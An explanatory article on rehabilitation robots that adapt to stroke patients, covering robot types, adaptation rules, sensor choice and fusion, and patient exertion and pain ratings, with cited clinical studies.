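# Therapeutic robots that learn from their users: monitoring, health inference and adaptive training

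## What therapeutic robots do and how they adapt

Therapeutic robots deliver, guide or supervise rehabilitation or care. Some hold a weak arm or leg and help it move. Others never touch the patient, but demonstrate an exercise and count the repetitions, or record how an older person is managing at home. Engineers began building therapeutic robots for stroke patients in the 1990s, and early models moved the limb along a preprogrammed path. Many newer ones record how the patient moves, use this data to estimate the patient's condition, and adjust the training to match. Adaptation means any change a robot makes to the physical help, exercise or instructions based on data about the individual patient.

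### Kinds of robot

A contact robot applies force to the body. The Armeo Spring, for example, is an exoskeleton, a jointed frame that runs along the outside of the arm. Its springs carry part of the arm's weight, so that someone too weak to lift the arm unaided can still practise reaching for targets on a screen. Sensors in the frame and handgrip log every movement. *AI-Powered Robotics Are Personalizing Rehabilitation* (Cuffari, 2026) describes software that searches the log for movement deficits, tracks recovery and adjusts later treatment. On the Armeo Spring's forerunner, a research device called Therapy-WREX, a clinician set the support by adding or removing elastic bands, according to *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009).

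Other contact robots have motors and can move a limb that hardly moves by itself, though how much they do for the patient varies a good deal. *On the correlation between training modalities and recovery stages* (Alvaro, Perrelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 118 papers on arm robots after stroke, sorts the training into modes. In passive training, the robot moves a limp arm. In assistive training, it helps throughout while the patient tries to move, and in active-assistive training, it helps only once the patient gets stuck. In active training, the patient does all the work while the robot records it. In resistive training, the robot adds a force for the patient to push against.

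A coaching robot instructs, demonstrates and encourages without applying force. HemiBot, which Soldi, Guerra and colleagues published in 2026, coaches people with unilateral spatial neglect, a condition in which a stroke survivor stops noticing one side of the surroundings. Their paper covers its design and technical validation, an early stage of development. It cites *Use of Socially Assistive Robots in Physiotherapy* (2025), a survey of robots that help patients through speech, gesture and company. A coach may not need a body, since a tablet can show the same exercise for far less money. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer mention the hypothesis that a physical presence motivates people better.

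Care robots for the home mostly monitor people and talk with them. ElliQ, a tabletop device that Intuition Robotics launched in 2022, chats with older people who live alone, reminds them about medicines and prompts them to report how they feel.

### Why therapy takes repetition and adjustment

Stroke is the main condition treated in this field. A stroke kills brain tissue by blocking or bursting a blood vessel. The *2026 Guideline for Adult Stroke Rehabilitation and Recovery* of the American Heart Association and American Stroke Association (Richards, Ifejika and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of patients with arm weakness in the first week as 48% to 57%. The dead tissue does not grow back, so recovery depends on plasticity, the capacity of the surviving brain to reorganise, which is high in the first weeks and then declines. Alvaro and colleagues point out that in the acute stage, the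 first seven days, the brain relearns most readily but the patient can barely move, while in the chronic stage, after six months, the patient may move fairly well but finds new skills harder to acquire.

Practice drives the reorganisation, and it takes a lot of practice. Richards and colleagues give their strongest class of recommendation to repetitive practice of everyday tasks that get harder as the patient improves. For walking, they cite analyses suggesting that patients need about 30 sessions for a clinically meaningful gain.

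More training can do harm. In a study of 2,104 stroke patients, larger doses of standing and walking in the first 24 hours after the stroke led to greater disability and more deaths. Difficulty also has to suit the patient, because always failing an exercise is discouraging. A stroke survivor in one of the studies by Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer's group asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" Too much help, on the other hand, makes people ease off. Patients with partial spinal cord injury used 60% less energy walking in a stiffly controlled gait robot than when therapists moved their legs by hand. Patients who start with similar impairments can also recover to very different degrees, so nobody can plan the whole programme on the first day, and a therapist or machine has to keep reassessing them.

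Stroke rehabilitation takes staff time that many services do not have. UK guidelines call for three hours of therapy a day, five days a week, though the amount depends on each person's needs, goals and tolerance, according to the *Therapy fact sheet* from SSNAP, the national stroke audit. On average, patients get therapy on three to four days a week in hospital and on one or two after they go home, according to Pickover's Press Association report of April 2026, *Stroke patients ‘failed every day’ due to rehabilitation gaps*. The report also covers a 2025 survey of 159 NHS services, in which community stroke services had 26% fewer physiotherapists than national guidance recommends, and acute stroke teams 15% fewer. In a member survey by the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy (2026), 68% of NHS physiotherapy staff reported recruitment freezes, up from 53% a year earlier.

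The gap is wider elsewhere. World Physiotherapy's *Session focuses on challenges for workforce planning* reports 0.3 physiotherapists per 10,000 people in the Africa region, compared with 13.7 in parts of Europe. A WHO policy brief estimates that about half of the people who need rehabilitation cannot get it.

Robots appeal because they do not tire. Cuffari reports that patients in RATULS, a large British trial of arm training, made 1,075 to 1,090 movement attempts in a single robot session, while observers of ordinary arm therapy often count only tens of functional movements. The counts are not fully comparable, since an attempted reach in a robot is a smaller action than picking up a cup, but the difference is still large. Richards and colleagues also find harmful events uncommon enough to call arm robots a safe option for practice with no therapist present. The staffing argument depends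 on this, because a robot saves no staff time if a therapist must stay beside it for the whole session. The argument is weaker where services cannot buy equipment, since they will also struggle to buy a robot. In the Chartered Society's survey, 65% of staff said they lacked the rehabilitation equipment their patients need.

### The adaptation loop

Adaptive robots of every kind work through some version of the same cycle. Take a woman who is practising reaching with a motorised arm.

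1. **Measure.** Sensors record the angle of her joints, the speed of her hand and the force between hand and handle. Some systems add heart rate, or electromyography (EMG), which picks up muscle activity through electrodes on the skin.
2. **Ask.** Between sets the robot prompts her to rate her effort, pain or tiredness.
3. **Infer.** Software combines the readings and answers into a health inference, an estimate of something no sensor reads directly, such as fatigue.
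4. **Choose.** A rule turns the estimate into a next step: a nearer target, say, or a rest.
5. **Act.** The motors, the screen or the voice carry out the choice.

When the cycle starts again, the sensors also pick up the effect of the robot's own action. If the motors push harder, the patient's hand travels further, and the log shows a longer reach even if she did less of the work. If the software treats the longer reach as recovery, it will base its next choice on a mistake. This is why the patient also makes unassisted test movements, which let the robot measure her own ability.

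Inference can also go wrong when every sensor works. Richards and colleagues grade walking exercise by heart rate reserve, the gap between a person's resting and maximal heart rates. Exercise that uses 40% to 60% of the reserve counts as moderate intensity, and anything above 60% counts as high. For a 70-year-old woman, the traditional formula of 220 minus age gives a maximum of 150 beats a minute. If her resting rate is 65, a reading of 105 uses 47% of her reserve, which is moderate. But if she takes beta-blockers, drugs that hold the heart rate down, one formula that Richards and colleagues give for such patients, 164 minus 0.7 times age, puts her maximum at 115. The same reading then uses 80% of her reserve, so a robot using the traditional formula would record a moderate session while she exercised at high intensity. Asking her how hard she was working might have exposed the mistake,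 and checking her prescriptions would have.

### Scores for effort and recovery

The usual way to have people rate their perceived exertion, or how hard the exercise feels, is a Borg scale, named after the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Borg. The original version runs from 6 (no exertion) to 20 (maximum exertion) because Borg wanted the rating times ten to roughly match a healthy adult's heart rate. A later version, CR10, runs from 0 to 10, with its labels spaced so that a 6 should feel about twice as hard as a 3.

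To measure recovery, clinicians use longer tests. The Fugl-Meyer Assessment measures impairment, meaning problems with movement itself. A clinician scores each of a series of movements the patient attempts, paying particular attention to whether the joints can move separately. After a stroke they often cannot, so lifting the shoulder also bends the elbow. The arm section is scored from 0 to 66, with higher scores being better, and takes about 20 minutes. The Action Research Arm Test (ARAT) measures what a person can do with the arm and hand. It has 19 tasks, such as gripping and moving blocks, cylinders and ball bearings. It is scored from 0 to 57 and takes about 15 minutes.

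A patient can score higher on the Fugl-Meyer and still be unable to button a shirt, so a claim that a robot "improved arm recovery" means little unless the reader knows which test was used. Both tests also take too long to repeat at every session, which is why researchers are interested in software that estimates the scores from sensor data.

### Time scales of adaptation

During a movement, control software recalculates the robot's force many times a second. The most common scheme acts like a spring, pulling the hand back harder the further it strays from the intended path. Often the robot applies no force within a margin around the path, because healthy people don't move in perfect lines either. Assist-as-needed control, which gives patients only the help they need to complete the movement, makes most of its adjustments at this speed.

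Between movements, sets or sessions, the robot changes its settings. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe a family of update rules that fits on one line:

Pᵢ₊₁ = f · Pᵢ + g · eᵢ

Here P is the setting, for instance the force of assistance, and i numbers the movements. The error, e, could be how far the hand stopped short. The gain, g, sets how strongly the robot responds to an error, and the forgetting factor, f, sets how much of the old setting carries over. Suppose the robot gives 10 newtons of help, f is 0.9, and g is half a newton per centimetre. If the patient stops 4 cm short, the next reach gets 9 + 2 = 11 newtons. If she hits the target, the next reach gets 9 newtons, and after another success the help falls to 8.1. If f were 1, the help would stay at 10 newtons for as long as she kept hitting the target, and she would face no new challenge. The number of repetitions, the choice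 of exercise and the tone of the spoken instructions can also change on this scale, and so can the patient model, which is the robot's stored estimate of one person's abilities, tolerance and progress.

The slowest adaptation happens away from the patient, when a developer retrains the software on recordings from many people and releases a new version. A bad release can do more harm than a bad setting in one person's session because it reaches every patient on the device at once. Johannes Lachner of Purdue University and Noah Geiger, a former visiting student at MIT, have built a contact robot that uses generative AI and force feedback to learn from therapists how much help to give, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), and Lachner now plans separate models for individual therapists.

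### Fixed rules and rules that change

The rule in the "choose" step is called the policy. It maps the robot's current estimate of the patient to its next action. A person can write a policy by hand, for example "if two reaches in a row fall short, bring the target two centimetres closer", or a program can derive one from data. In reinforcement learning, a common method for deriving a policy, the developer defines a reward, a number that scores the result of each action. The program tries many actions and shifts the policy towards those that collect the most reward over time.

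If the program earns a point for every completed reach, the most reliable way to score is to push the arm to the target every time, so the patient doesn't need to try. Subtracting points for each newton of help makes this less rewarding.

A robot can adapt without learning. The update rule above changes the assistance after every reach, but the rule itself does not change, because f and g stay as an engineer set them. MIT-MANUS, one of the first robots for arm training, used a rule of this sort to adjust its stiffness and timing to the patient. Cuffari contrasts older robots, which mostly deliver predefined movements, with AI-enabled ones that learn continuously from the patient's data. This contrast leaves out MIT-MANUS, as well as policies that a developer trains once on data and then freezes before any patient uses them.

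Researchers can check whether a robot's policy is fixed by feeding it the same recorded session a month apart, from the same starting settings, and comparing what it does. If the outputs match, apart from any deliberate randomness, the policy is fixed, however it was created. If they differ, the policy has changed, and earlier safety tests may no longer apply to it.

### Clinical use in 2025 and 2026

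Accounts differ on how widely rehabilitation robots are used. Cuffari, writing in August 2026, calls conventional ones widely used. In *Rehabilitation robotics and allied digital technologies*, a position paper of July 2025, members of the Fit for Medical Robotics initiative call their uptake in clinics "very low" compared with what studies of their benefits would suggest, and say they are found mainly in research settings and rich countries. Price probably explains much of the difference, since a specialist centre may own several robots while ordinary clinics own none. According to the protocol for *Telerehabilitation robotics for upper limb rehabilitation after stroke (TRUST)*, a planned multi-site trial, a commercial system costs 100,000 to 500,000 Singapore dollars, excluding floor space and technical support.

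Some therapists use robots in routine care. *The use of robotic upper limb therapy in routine clinical practice* (Flynn, Froude and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with nine Australian therapists who had used an arm robot with stroke patients. That sample is too small to show how common the practice is.

Richards and colleagues consider it reasonable to add robot therapy to standard treatment for moderate to severe arm weakness, mainly because it provides more practice, but they do not find it superior to other therapy. They advise against choosing robot-assisted gait training over ordinary walking practice for people who can already walk, since the results are similar and the machines are expensive. Evidence on robot-assisted gait training for people who cannot walk remains limited.

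This evidence settles little about robots that learn. Cuffari describes AI in rehabilitation robots as investigational and notes the lack of large trials, but also says that AI software analyses the Armeo Spring's records. Plausibly, software that analyses records between sessions has reached clinics, while robots whose policy changes during treatment mostly have not. Manufacturers are still working through approvals. Xiangyu Medical, a Chinese manufacturer, told investors in November 2026 that its rehabilitation robots were in a "product registration and clinical penetration phase" (Gasgoo, 2026, *Rehabilitation Robots Are Reaching Top Hospitals, but Regulatory Approval Remains a Key Hurdle*). Lachner says early robotic experiments have shown that his approach is feasible, but the long-term clinical study is still to come. Richards and colleagues think household robots and home sensors may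 help people do more after a stroke, but they also want larger trials to confirm it.

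## Choosing sensors and joining their data

The adaptation loop starts with sensor readings, which can often mean more than one thing. Well-chosen sensors narrow down the possible meanings without taking much of the patient's time.

### Sensors in the robot

A joint encoder measures the angle of a motor or hinge. Contact robots already need encoders for their own control, so they put no extra burden on the patient. Developers use the data to work out how far, fast and smoothly she moves. But encoders measure the robot's joint, and her arm moves differently from the robot if a strap slips or the frame sits slightly off her elbow.

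Force sensors measure how hard the patient and the robot push on each other, which developers usually interpret as effort or resistance. *Recent Advances in Sensor-Based Upper-Limb and Hand Exoskeletons for Post-Stroke Rehabilitation* (Borboni, Verzeletti and colleagues, 2026) describes designs with sensors in the handle, in the joints, or against the finger segments, where high pressure can reveal a badly fitting frame before it injures the skin. Estimating force from motor current saves buying a sensor, but friction and noise make the estimate less accurate when forces change quickly.

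An accurate force reading can still mislead, because a limp leg resting on the robot presses on it much as a resisting leg does. *Semantic–Physical Sensor Fusion for Safe Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Dual-Arm Rehabilitation* (Zhu, Wang and Shang, 2026) describes this problem and uses a mechanical model to subtract the leg's weight and inertia and estimate the torque produced by the patient's own muscles. In a test on a motorised artificial leg with a sensor in its knee, the estimate was off by an average of 18.5% of the torque's range. For patients, the method takes the limb's mass from standard body proportions, which adds another error.

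### Sensors on the patient, and cameras

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) is a small worn sensor that records how a limb segment turns and accelerates. Software adds up the turning speed over time to get an angle, so small errors accumulate and the angle drifts. *An adaptive hand exoskeleton rehabilitation training system integrating virtual reality* (Cui, 2025) reports a drift of 0.6 degrees a minute after correction, which would reach 12 degrees in a 20-minute session if it always went the same way. The software also needs to know how each unit sits on the limb. *Feasibility study of a sensor-to-segment calibration method* (Favata, Marzabal-Gatell and colleagues, 2025) describes the reliable ways of measuring this as too complex for many clinics and homes, and tested a picture-based method on ten healthy people. The meta-analysis *Concurrent validity of inertial measurement units in range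 of motion measurements* found that IMUs agreed well with optical motion capture overall, but less well for shoulder rotation and sideways wrist movement.

Cameras can track a patient's movements without her wearing any sensors. Software locates her joints in each frame, typically 30 to 60 times a second, and a coaching robot can use their positions to check posture and count repetitions. Poor light and hidden limbs cause most of the problems. Patients may also object to a camera in the bedroom.

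Developers use EMG to estimate effort, fatigue and the intention to move. The signal starts before the limb moves, so the robot can respond sooner. However, the signal varies from day to day and with small shifts in electrode position. After a stroke, muscles may tighten involuntarily or opposing muscles may contract together, so a strong signal does not necessarily mean that the person is trying hard to move. EMG also requires someone to find the right muscles and attach the electrodes.

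EMG fails almost completely when therapists stimulate the muscle electrically during training, because the stimulation drowns out the muscle's own electrical signal. *A Mechanomyography-Based Integrated Sensing-Stimulation System for Fatigue-Aware Neuromuscular Therapy* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the muscle's vibrations instead and recognised fatigue with up to 96% accuracy. The study defined fatigue using EMG from voluntary movements, so the result mostly shows that the two signals agree.

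Robots monitor heart rate for signs of overexertion, using chest electrodes (electrocardiography, ECG) or an optical sensor on the wrist. Movement disturbs both measurements. Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become active, which developers take as a sign of stress or arousal, though a warm room can raise it too. Its electrodes usually sit on the fingers or palm, which is awkward in hand therapy.

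EEG measures brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, and developers use it to estimate attention or to detect a movement the patient only imagines. It can help people who produce too little muscle activity for EMG. *Multimodal Information Fusion for Control of Rehabilitation Robots in Motor Dysfunction* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual amplitude of EEG as about 50 microvolts, while EMG at the skin can reach 1,500, so muscle activity from a clenched jaw can mask the EEG signal. The patient may also have to wear a cap with conductive gel and sit through a calibration. In *Multimodal Evaluation of Mental Workload and Engagement in Upper-Limb Robot-Assisted Motor Tasks*, thirty healthy people trained with an arm robot at three levels of assistance. Their ECG measure changed with the level, in line with their questionnaire answers, but the EEG indicators did not. EEG was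 the most burdensome sensor in this study and added the least, though it may do better in harder tasks, since these movements were simple and repetitive.

Borboni and colleagues consider IMUs and simple EMG triggers the most practical choices for unsupervised home use, and regard EEG as mainly a laboratory tool.

### When a second signal helps

Suppose the heart rate of the woman practising with the motorised arm jumps. She may be working harder, she may be nervous about the machine, or the cuff may be pinching her. If the cuff is the cause but the robot assumes effort and offers a rest, the cuff will still pinch when she starts again. Rundo, Musso and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multimodal Sensing and Digital Biomarkers in Virtual Reality-Based Cognitive Rehabilitation* that adding sensors is valuable when it resolves this kind of ambiguity, but not for its own sake.

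A second signal can distinguish between competing explanations only if it behaves differently under each. In a hypothetical example, effort and anxiety are equally likely at first. If the force the user applies rises in 80% of effortful episodes and 20% of anxious ones, a rise in force increases the probability of effort from 50% to 80%. If skin conductance rises in 80% of both, a rise leaves the probability at 50%, however accurate the sensor is. But force won't distinguish anxiety from discomfort caused by a pinching cuff, where the simplest second signal is the user's answer to a question.

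Adding data about the movement itself often improves accuracy more than adding another body signal. *Emotion- and Performance-in-the-Loop* summarises results from Novak and colleagues, who estimated how patients were coping with arm exercises. Body signals alone gave about 60% accuracy, and adding task performance and movement data raised it to between 82% and 89%.

Force data can also need a body signal to supplement it, which is why a platform at the University of Utah has EMG electrodes. *Characterizing Healthy & Post-Stroke Neuromotor Behavior During 6D Upper-Limb Isometric Gaming* (Anand, Parra and colleagues, 2026) explains that different combinations of muscles can produce the same push, so force data can show that a patient completed the task without showing whether she did it by tensing opposing muscles.

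### Joining the streams on one platform

*Transformer-Based Trajectory Prescription for sEMG-Optimizing Robot-Mediated Rehabilitation* (Parra, Khoshnami and colleagues, 2026) extends the Utah platform, an end-effector robot, meaning it connects to the patient only at the hand. The user grips a handle on the stationary robot arm and pushes on it to make a ball on a screen follow a moving target. The researchers want to choose target paths that make a person use particular muscles in a particular pattern.

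The platform records force at 1,000 readings a second (1,000 Hz), game data at 60 Hz and EMG from eight muscles at 2,220 Hz. The researchers' model works on 10-second windows, each covering 10,000 force readings, 600 game frames and 22,200 EMG readings per muscle, and software has to line them up.

The clocks in separate devices keep slightly different time. Parra and colleagues synchronise their data streams through Redis, a database that several programs can write to at once. Many laboratories use the Lab Streaming Layer, free software that timestamps every sample and corrects for differences between the computers' clocks. *The lab streaming layer for synchronized multimodal recording* reports millisecond precision, but notes that the software cannot measure the delay inside a device before the data reach the computer.

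A delay between sensor streams can be a larger error than jitter in their timing. For the *Everyday Activity Science and Engineering Table Setting Dataset*, researchers measured an average jitter of 0.98 milliseconds. Their video ran at 30 frames a second, which limits its precision to 33 milliseconds, and when they clapped as a test, they could confirm only that the video streams were aligned to within 0.4 seconds. A hand moving at 50 cm a second travels 20 cm in 0.4 seconds. A clap or a tap on the force sensor is an easy test, and worth repeating at the end of a session to catch clocks that have drifted apart.

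Cui estimates the remaining lag from the patient's own data by finding the shift at which muscle activity and joint speed match best. But there is a real delay between muscle activity and joint movement, and Cui counts a shorter delay as a sign of recovery. Correcting the lag this way could erase part of that delay.

Parra and colleagues filter the EMG to remove noise and mains hum, make all values positive, and smooth them over 200 readings (about 90 milliseconds). They then resample the stream to 1,000 Hz to match the force data. Smoothing before resampling matters most when the common rate is low, like the 100 Hz that Cui uses. A stream can carry frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, and most EMG energy lies between 50 and 200 Hz, so 100 Hz is too low for raw EMG. It is enough for the smoothed curve, which changes slowly.

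For an earlier version of the platform, Anand and colleagues matched each game frame to the nearest force reading, provided the two were no more than 1 millisecond apart. At 1,000 Hz, every frame should fall within half a millisecond of a reading, so a frame without a match suggests lost data or a clock fault.

Some systems avoid resampling. *A Flow-Theoretic Multimodal Control Framework Fusing Mental and Physical Engagement* (2026) describes an arm trainer that records EEG at 250 Hz and EMG at 1,000 Hz. Its software divides both signals into the same one-second windows, starting a new window every quarter of a second, and summarises each signal once per window. This works for estimating engagement, but a one-second summary is too slow for correcting a reach in progress.

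Sensor data need calibration because the same raw reading rarely means the same thing in two people. Anand and colleagues remove the constant offset from each force signal and scale each muscle's EMG to the highest value that person reached in any trial. A robot working live can't scale EMG this way because the highest value isn't available until the session ends. It needs a short test beforehand to measure the patient's maximum, which will change as a weak patient recovers.

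Parra and colleagues also adjust the model itself for each new user, who performs one or more tracking tasks of up to a minute each. Retraining then takes about 35 seconds, so the whole process takes less than four minutes with three one-minute tasks. In six people whose data were not used in the original training, this reduced the error by roughly 2% to 12%. All 16 people in the main data set were healthy and aged 19 to 47, so nobody knows yet whether a few minutes would be enough for a stroke patient.

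Cui's software updates each baseline by mixing in 1% to 5% of the newest value, which removes slow sensor drift. But the baseline also absorbs half of any lasting change after 14 updates at 5%, or after 69 at 1%. A patient who gradually gets worse over weeks could therefore keep scoring as normal. Storing the original baseline alongside the moving one makes the decline visible.

### Missing data

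Electrodes peel off and wireless links drop, leaving gaps in the data. Software can fill a short gap by interpolating between the readings on either side. In live use the later reading does not exist yet, so the software has to hold the last value or mark the data as missing. Cui's system fills short gaps and gives a score less weight when data quality is poor. After this, 93.4% of the time windows were usable on average.

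Sweat and vigorous movement loosen electrodes, so gaps in the data may cluster in the hardest minutes of training, when signs of fatigue matter most. The average amount of missing data can hide this pattern, so a developer should compare the missing periods with the rest of the session before filling them in.

A robot can also act on outdated sensor data. Zhu and colleagues' robot keeps the latest result from each sensor in a shared table and deletes entries more than 5 seconds old. It makes a decision about every 223 milliseconds, so if something blocks the camera's view, the robot could base more than 20 decisions on the same old picture, and a patient could fall in that time.

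### Fusing readings or estimates

Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways of combining signals. Data-level fusion feeds the aligned raw readings into one model, which can find patterns across sensors but needs accurate timing and a lot of computation. Feature-level fusion reduces each signal to a few summary numbers before combining them. Decision-level fusion makes a separate estimate from each sensor and then combines the estimates, for instance by voting. The system can keep working when one sensor drops out, but it loses relationships between signals, such as the delay between a muscle's activity and the movement. A common compromise is to fuse similar sensors early and very different ones, such as EEG and EMG, late.

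When two sensors measure the same thing, a weighted average is often enough. If an IMU's elbow angle has a typical error of 4 degrees and a camera's has 2, weighting each by the inverse of its squared error gives the IMU 20% and the camera 80%. The combined error is about 1.8 degrees if the errors are independent. If a loose sleeve causes an error in both sensors, averaging won't remove it.

More elaborate weighting brings modest gains. In *Action-Aware Multimodal Wavelet Fusion Network for Quantitative Elbow Motor Function Assessment*, adjusting the weights to each signal's reliability improved accuracy by 1.9% over joining the features. Many systems with several sensors don't fuse their data. According to the scoping review *Sensor-Based Hand and Upper-Limb Movement Intention Recognition in Post-Stroke Rehabilitation*, these systems often use the extra sensors only for monitoring or assessment,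 while a single signal controls the device.

### Studies that remove sensors

Researchers measure a sensor's contribution by removing it and seeing how much the model's performance drops. They can retrain the model without the sensor to find out whether it was worth buying, or remove it from an already trained model to see what happens if it fails during a session. The drop in performance can differ a lot between the two tests.

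Cui ran such a test with stroke patients, using the 18 of 24 with complete recordings. The software estimated Fugl-Meyer scores from movement data and EMG. Without EMG, the share of variation it explained fell from 72% to 58%, and its average error rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. But clinicians tested the patients only twice, four weeks apart, and Cui estimated most of the scores in between by assuming steady improvement. The paper also gives two different totals for the number of sessions. The results are fair evidence that EMG carries information IMUs lack, but they only weakly support any estimate of how much.

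*An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling* (2026) reports a test that used four body signals to classify pain as absent, in the arm or in the hand. It measures performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms.

| Signals | F1 |
|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 0.472 |
| Skin conductance and pulse | 0.512 |
| Skin conductance, pulse and breathing | 0.497 |
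| All four, including blood oxygen | 0.539 |

Two sensors gave 95% of the full score, and a third made it slightly worse. With a neural network in place of the decision-tree model, adding the pulse signal to skin conductance lowered the score from 0.430 to 0.416. No combination was accurate enough to manage pain. In *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025), by contrast, the full set of wearable sensors always did best at recognising mental load, stress and exercise, and removing skin conductance or temperature caused some of the largest drops in performance. A sensor's value depends on the task and the model, so results from one system do not transfer safely to another.

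Simulations suggest looking first at data the system already has. In *Real-Time Physiological Fatigue Prediction for Human–Robot Collaborative Manufacturing Using Wearable Sensor Fusion*, a simulated study of factory work, removing three variables that the factory already logs reduced accuracy by 5.0 percentage points, more than removing six motion sensors did. The logged variables alone gave 63.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. These numbers depend on how the researchers built the simulation, but a therapy robot has similar data, since it already logs repetitions, minutes since the last rest and the amount of help it gives. In *Reliability-aware multimodal sensor fusion for human motion monitoring with safety-constrained neurorobotic feedback*, which uses synthetic sports data, some estimates improved when a sensor was missing.

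Removing sensors one at a time can understate the value of those that carry the same information. Dropping either of two such sensors has little effect on performance, but dropping both may greatly reduce it.

### When to leave a sensor out

Before adding a sensor, the developer should write down which decision it would change. If the robot would offer the same rest or target whatever the reading, the sensor isn't worth having, even if it improves a score.

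If a sensor could change a decision, the next step is to build the system with the free data, add the sensor, retrain, and compare the two versions on patients whose data were not used in training. The developer should also count how many patients' predictions improved with the sensor and how many got worse. When Cui tested the model on one left-out patient at a time, the share of variation it explained ranged from 51% to 79%, so a small average gain could come from two or three people.

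Attaching sensors also takes time away from therapy. If electrodes take five minutes to attach and the patient has a 20-minute slot, she loses a quarter of her practice time, and a slightly better estimate of fatigue is unlikely to make up for that. The same sensor may be worth using once a week for an assessment. For home use, the patient has to be able to put it on correctly by herself, possibly with one working hand.

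## Asking the patient and comparing the answers with the sensors

A robot has to ask the patient whether a movement hurts, how hard it feels, what she wants to be able to do again, and whether she is willing to go on today, because sensors cannot measure these things. Asking requires no electrodes, but the answers also contain errors, and some patients cannot answer in words.

### What only the patient can report

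Pain is the clearest example, because body signals are a poor substitute for the patient's own report, as the earlier test of pain classification showed. Sensors can partly measure effort, since the heart speeds up with hard work, but the feeling of effort also includes breathlessness and muscle strain. A weak arm can tire without straining the heart, so a patient may find a reach very hard while her pulse barely changes.

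Sensor readings show almost nothing about a patient's goals or willingness to train. Two patients with the same reaching log may need different practice because one wants to cook again and the other wants to return to decorating. Someone should ask about goals at the start and every few weeks after that, and about willingness before every session, because a bad night can change it.

Each question should cover one thing. A patient asked "How was that?" may answer about pain, effort or boredom, and the software has to guess which.

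### Scales, spoken questions and buttons

A scale on a tablet gives the software a number it can use directly, but the patient needs a free hand and enough attention to read. *AktivTalk* (Islambouli, Geiger and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reporting exertion on a phone app while 20 healthy adults pedalled an exercise bike. Every minute the participants read a 30-word text aloud and reported their exertion. In one 10-minute block they set a slider on the 6-to-20 Borg scale. In another they took the Talk Test, which clinicians use to judge exercise intensity, by answering "yes", "not sure" or "no" to whether they could still speak comfortably.

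Participants found both the slider and the three-choice question easy, but the slider took slightly more effort when they were working hard. The cruder three-choice answers still tracked heart rate, which averaged 130 beats a minute at "yes", 152 at "not sure" and 165 at "no". A robot could therefore offer the slider during light exercise and three large choices during hard exercise.

Spoken questions leave the hands free, which matters when one arm is strapped into a machine and the other is holding on, but patients do not necessarily find talking easier. *Multimodal interactive assistance for inclusive collection of patient-reported outcome measures* (Marquardt, Graf and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 90 patients at a German rehabilitation clinic. Each patient answered half of an 82-item health questionnaire on a plain tablet, and the other half with an assistant that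 read the questions aloud and accepted spoken or tapped answers. The assistant was a robot, an animated figure or just a voice. Using it added about 8 to 10 points of mental effort on a scale from 0 to 150, with no clear difference between the three forms. Patients who called their own health bad reported almost no extra effort. Only 32% of patients would use the assistant again, while 54% preferred the tablet alone. One question between sets is far less tiring than 41 in a row, but the result is a good reason to offer touch as well as speech.

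The first speech recogniser in that trial also worked poorly on very short answers, which are what people give when a robot asks for a number. The team replaced it and added a confirmation step. When recognition was uncertain, the assistant repeated the answer and asked for a yes or no.

A patient who is out of breath or cannot find the word can still press a button. The button sends only one message, such as "stop" or "I need help", so the robot then has to ask what is wrong. The button should be within reach of the patient's stronger hand.

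### How often to ask

The recordings in the Talk Test study lasted 15 seconds. Cyclists can talk while they pedal, but a patient concentrating on a reach usually can't. If she has to stop moving to answer, a 15-second exchange every minute uses a quarter of her practice time, while one every seven minutes uses less than 4%.

The interval between questions also depends on how quickly the answer goes out of date. Exertion can change within a set, so a rating after each set or every few minutes is reasonable. Pain can start at any moment, so the button should always work, and the robot should ask about pain after the first few repetitions of any new exercise.

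A sudden change in a sensor reading is a good reason to ask the patient an extra question, but the robot also needs ratings from ordinary minutes to learn which rating normally goes with which heart rate in that patient.

### Why ratings run low or high

*Artificial intelligence and the future of patient-centered outcomes*, a 2025 commentary, points out that one patient's "2" on a rating scale may not mean the same as another's. A robot avoids part of this problem by comparing each patient's rating with her earlier ones.

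Older heart patients often rate their exertion lower than therapists expect. Büsching and Schmid (2025), in *6-Minute Walk Test*, interviewed ten patients who had rated their exertion below 7 out of 10 after being asked to walk as far as they could in six minutes. The therapists had expected ratings of 7 to 10. Some patients had held back because they were afraid, and some thought that moderate effort was right for their age. Others had trouble with the scale itself. One 66-year-old man explained, "when I'm really at the limit, then I say six or five".

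These patients need different responses from a robot. Someone who walked slowly out of fear gave a correct low rating and may be able to do more. But if someone calls his maximum a six, a robot aiming for a seven would push him past his limit. Their ratings look the same, but a heart-rate reading can often tell them apart. The interviews cannot show how common either case is, because the researchers recruited only people with low ratings.

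Ratings can also be high. *Variables influencing wearable sensor outcome estimates* (the 2018 pilot study in stroke and spinal cord injury) found that patients rated the same activities as harder than healthy people did. This isn't necessarily a bias, because walking with a weak leg takes more effort.

Across the studies that Büsching and Schmid cite, the correlation between Borg ratings and heart rate was about 0.62, which means that heart rate accounts for roughly 38% of the variation in ratings. In less fit people, the correlation was 0.52. In *Reliability, Responsiveness, and Validity of the Visual Analog Fatigue Scale*, a small study of people with chronic stroke, the correlation between rated fatigue after exertion and the rise in heart rate was 0.74. None of these correlations is high enough for one measure to replace the other.

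Büsching and Schmid cite evidence that practice with the scale helps. A robot can spend a few minutes of the first session asking the patient to rate sitting still, an easy movement and a hard one.

### When speech or thinking is impaired

Many stroke survivors have aphasia, a loss of language that can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing. A patient with aphasia may misunderstand a spoken question, or know the answer but say the wrong word.

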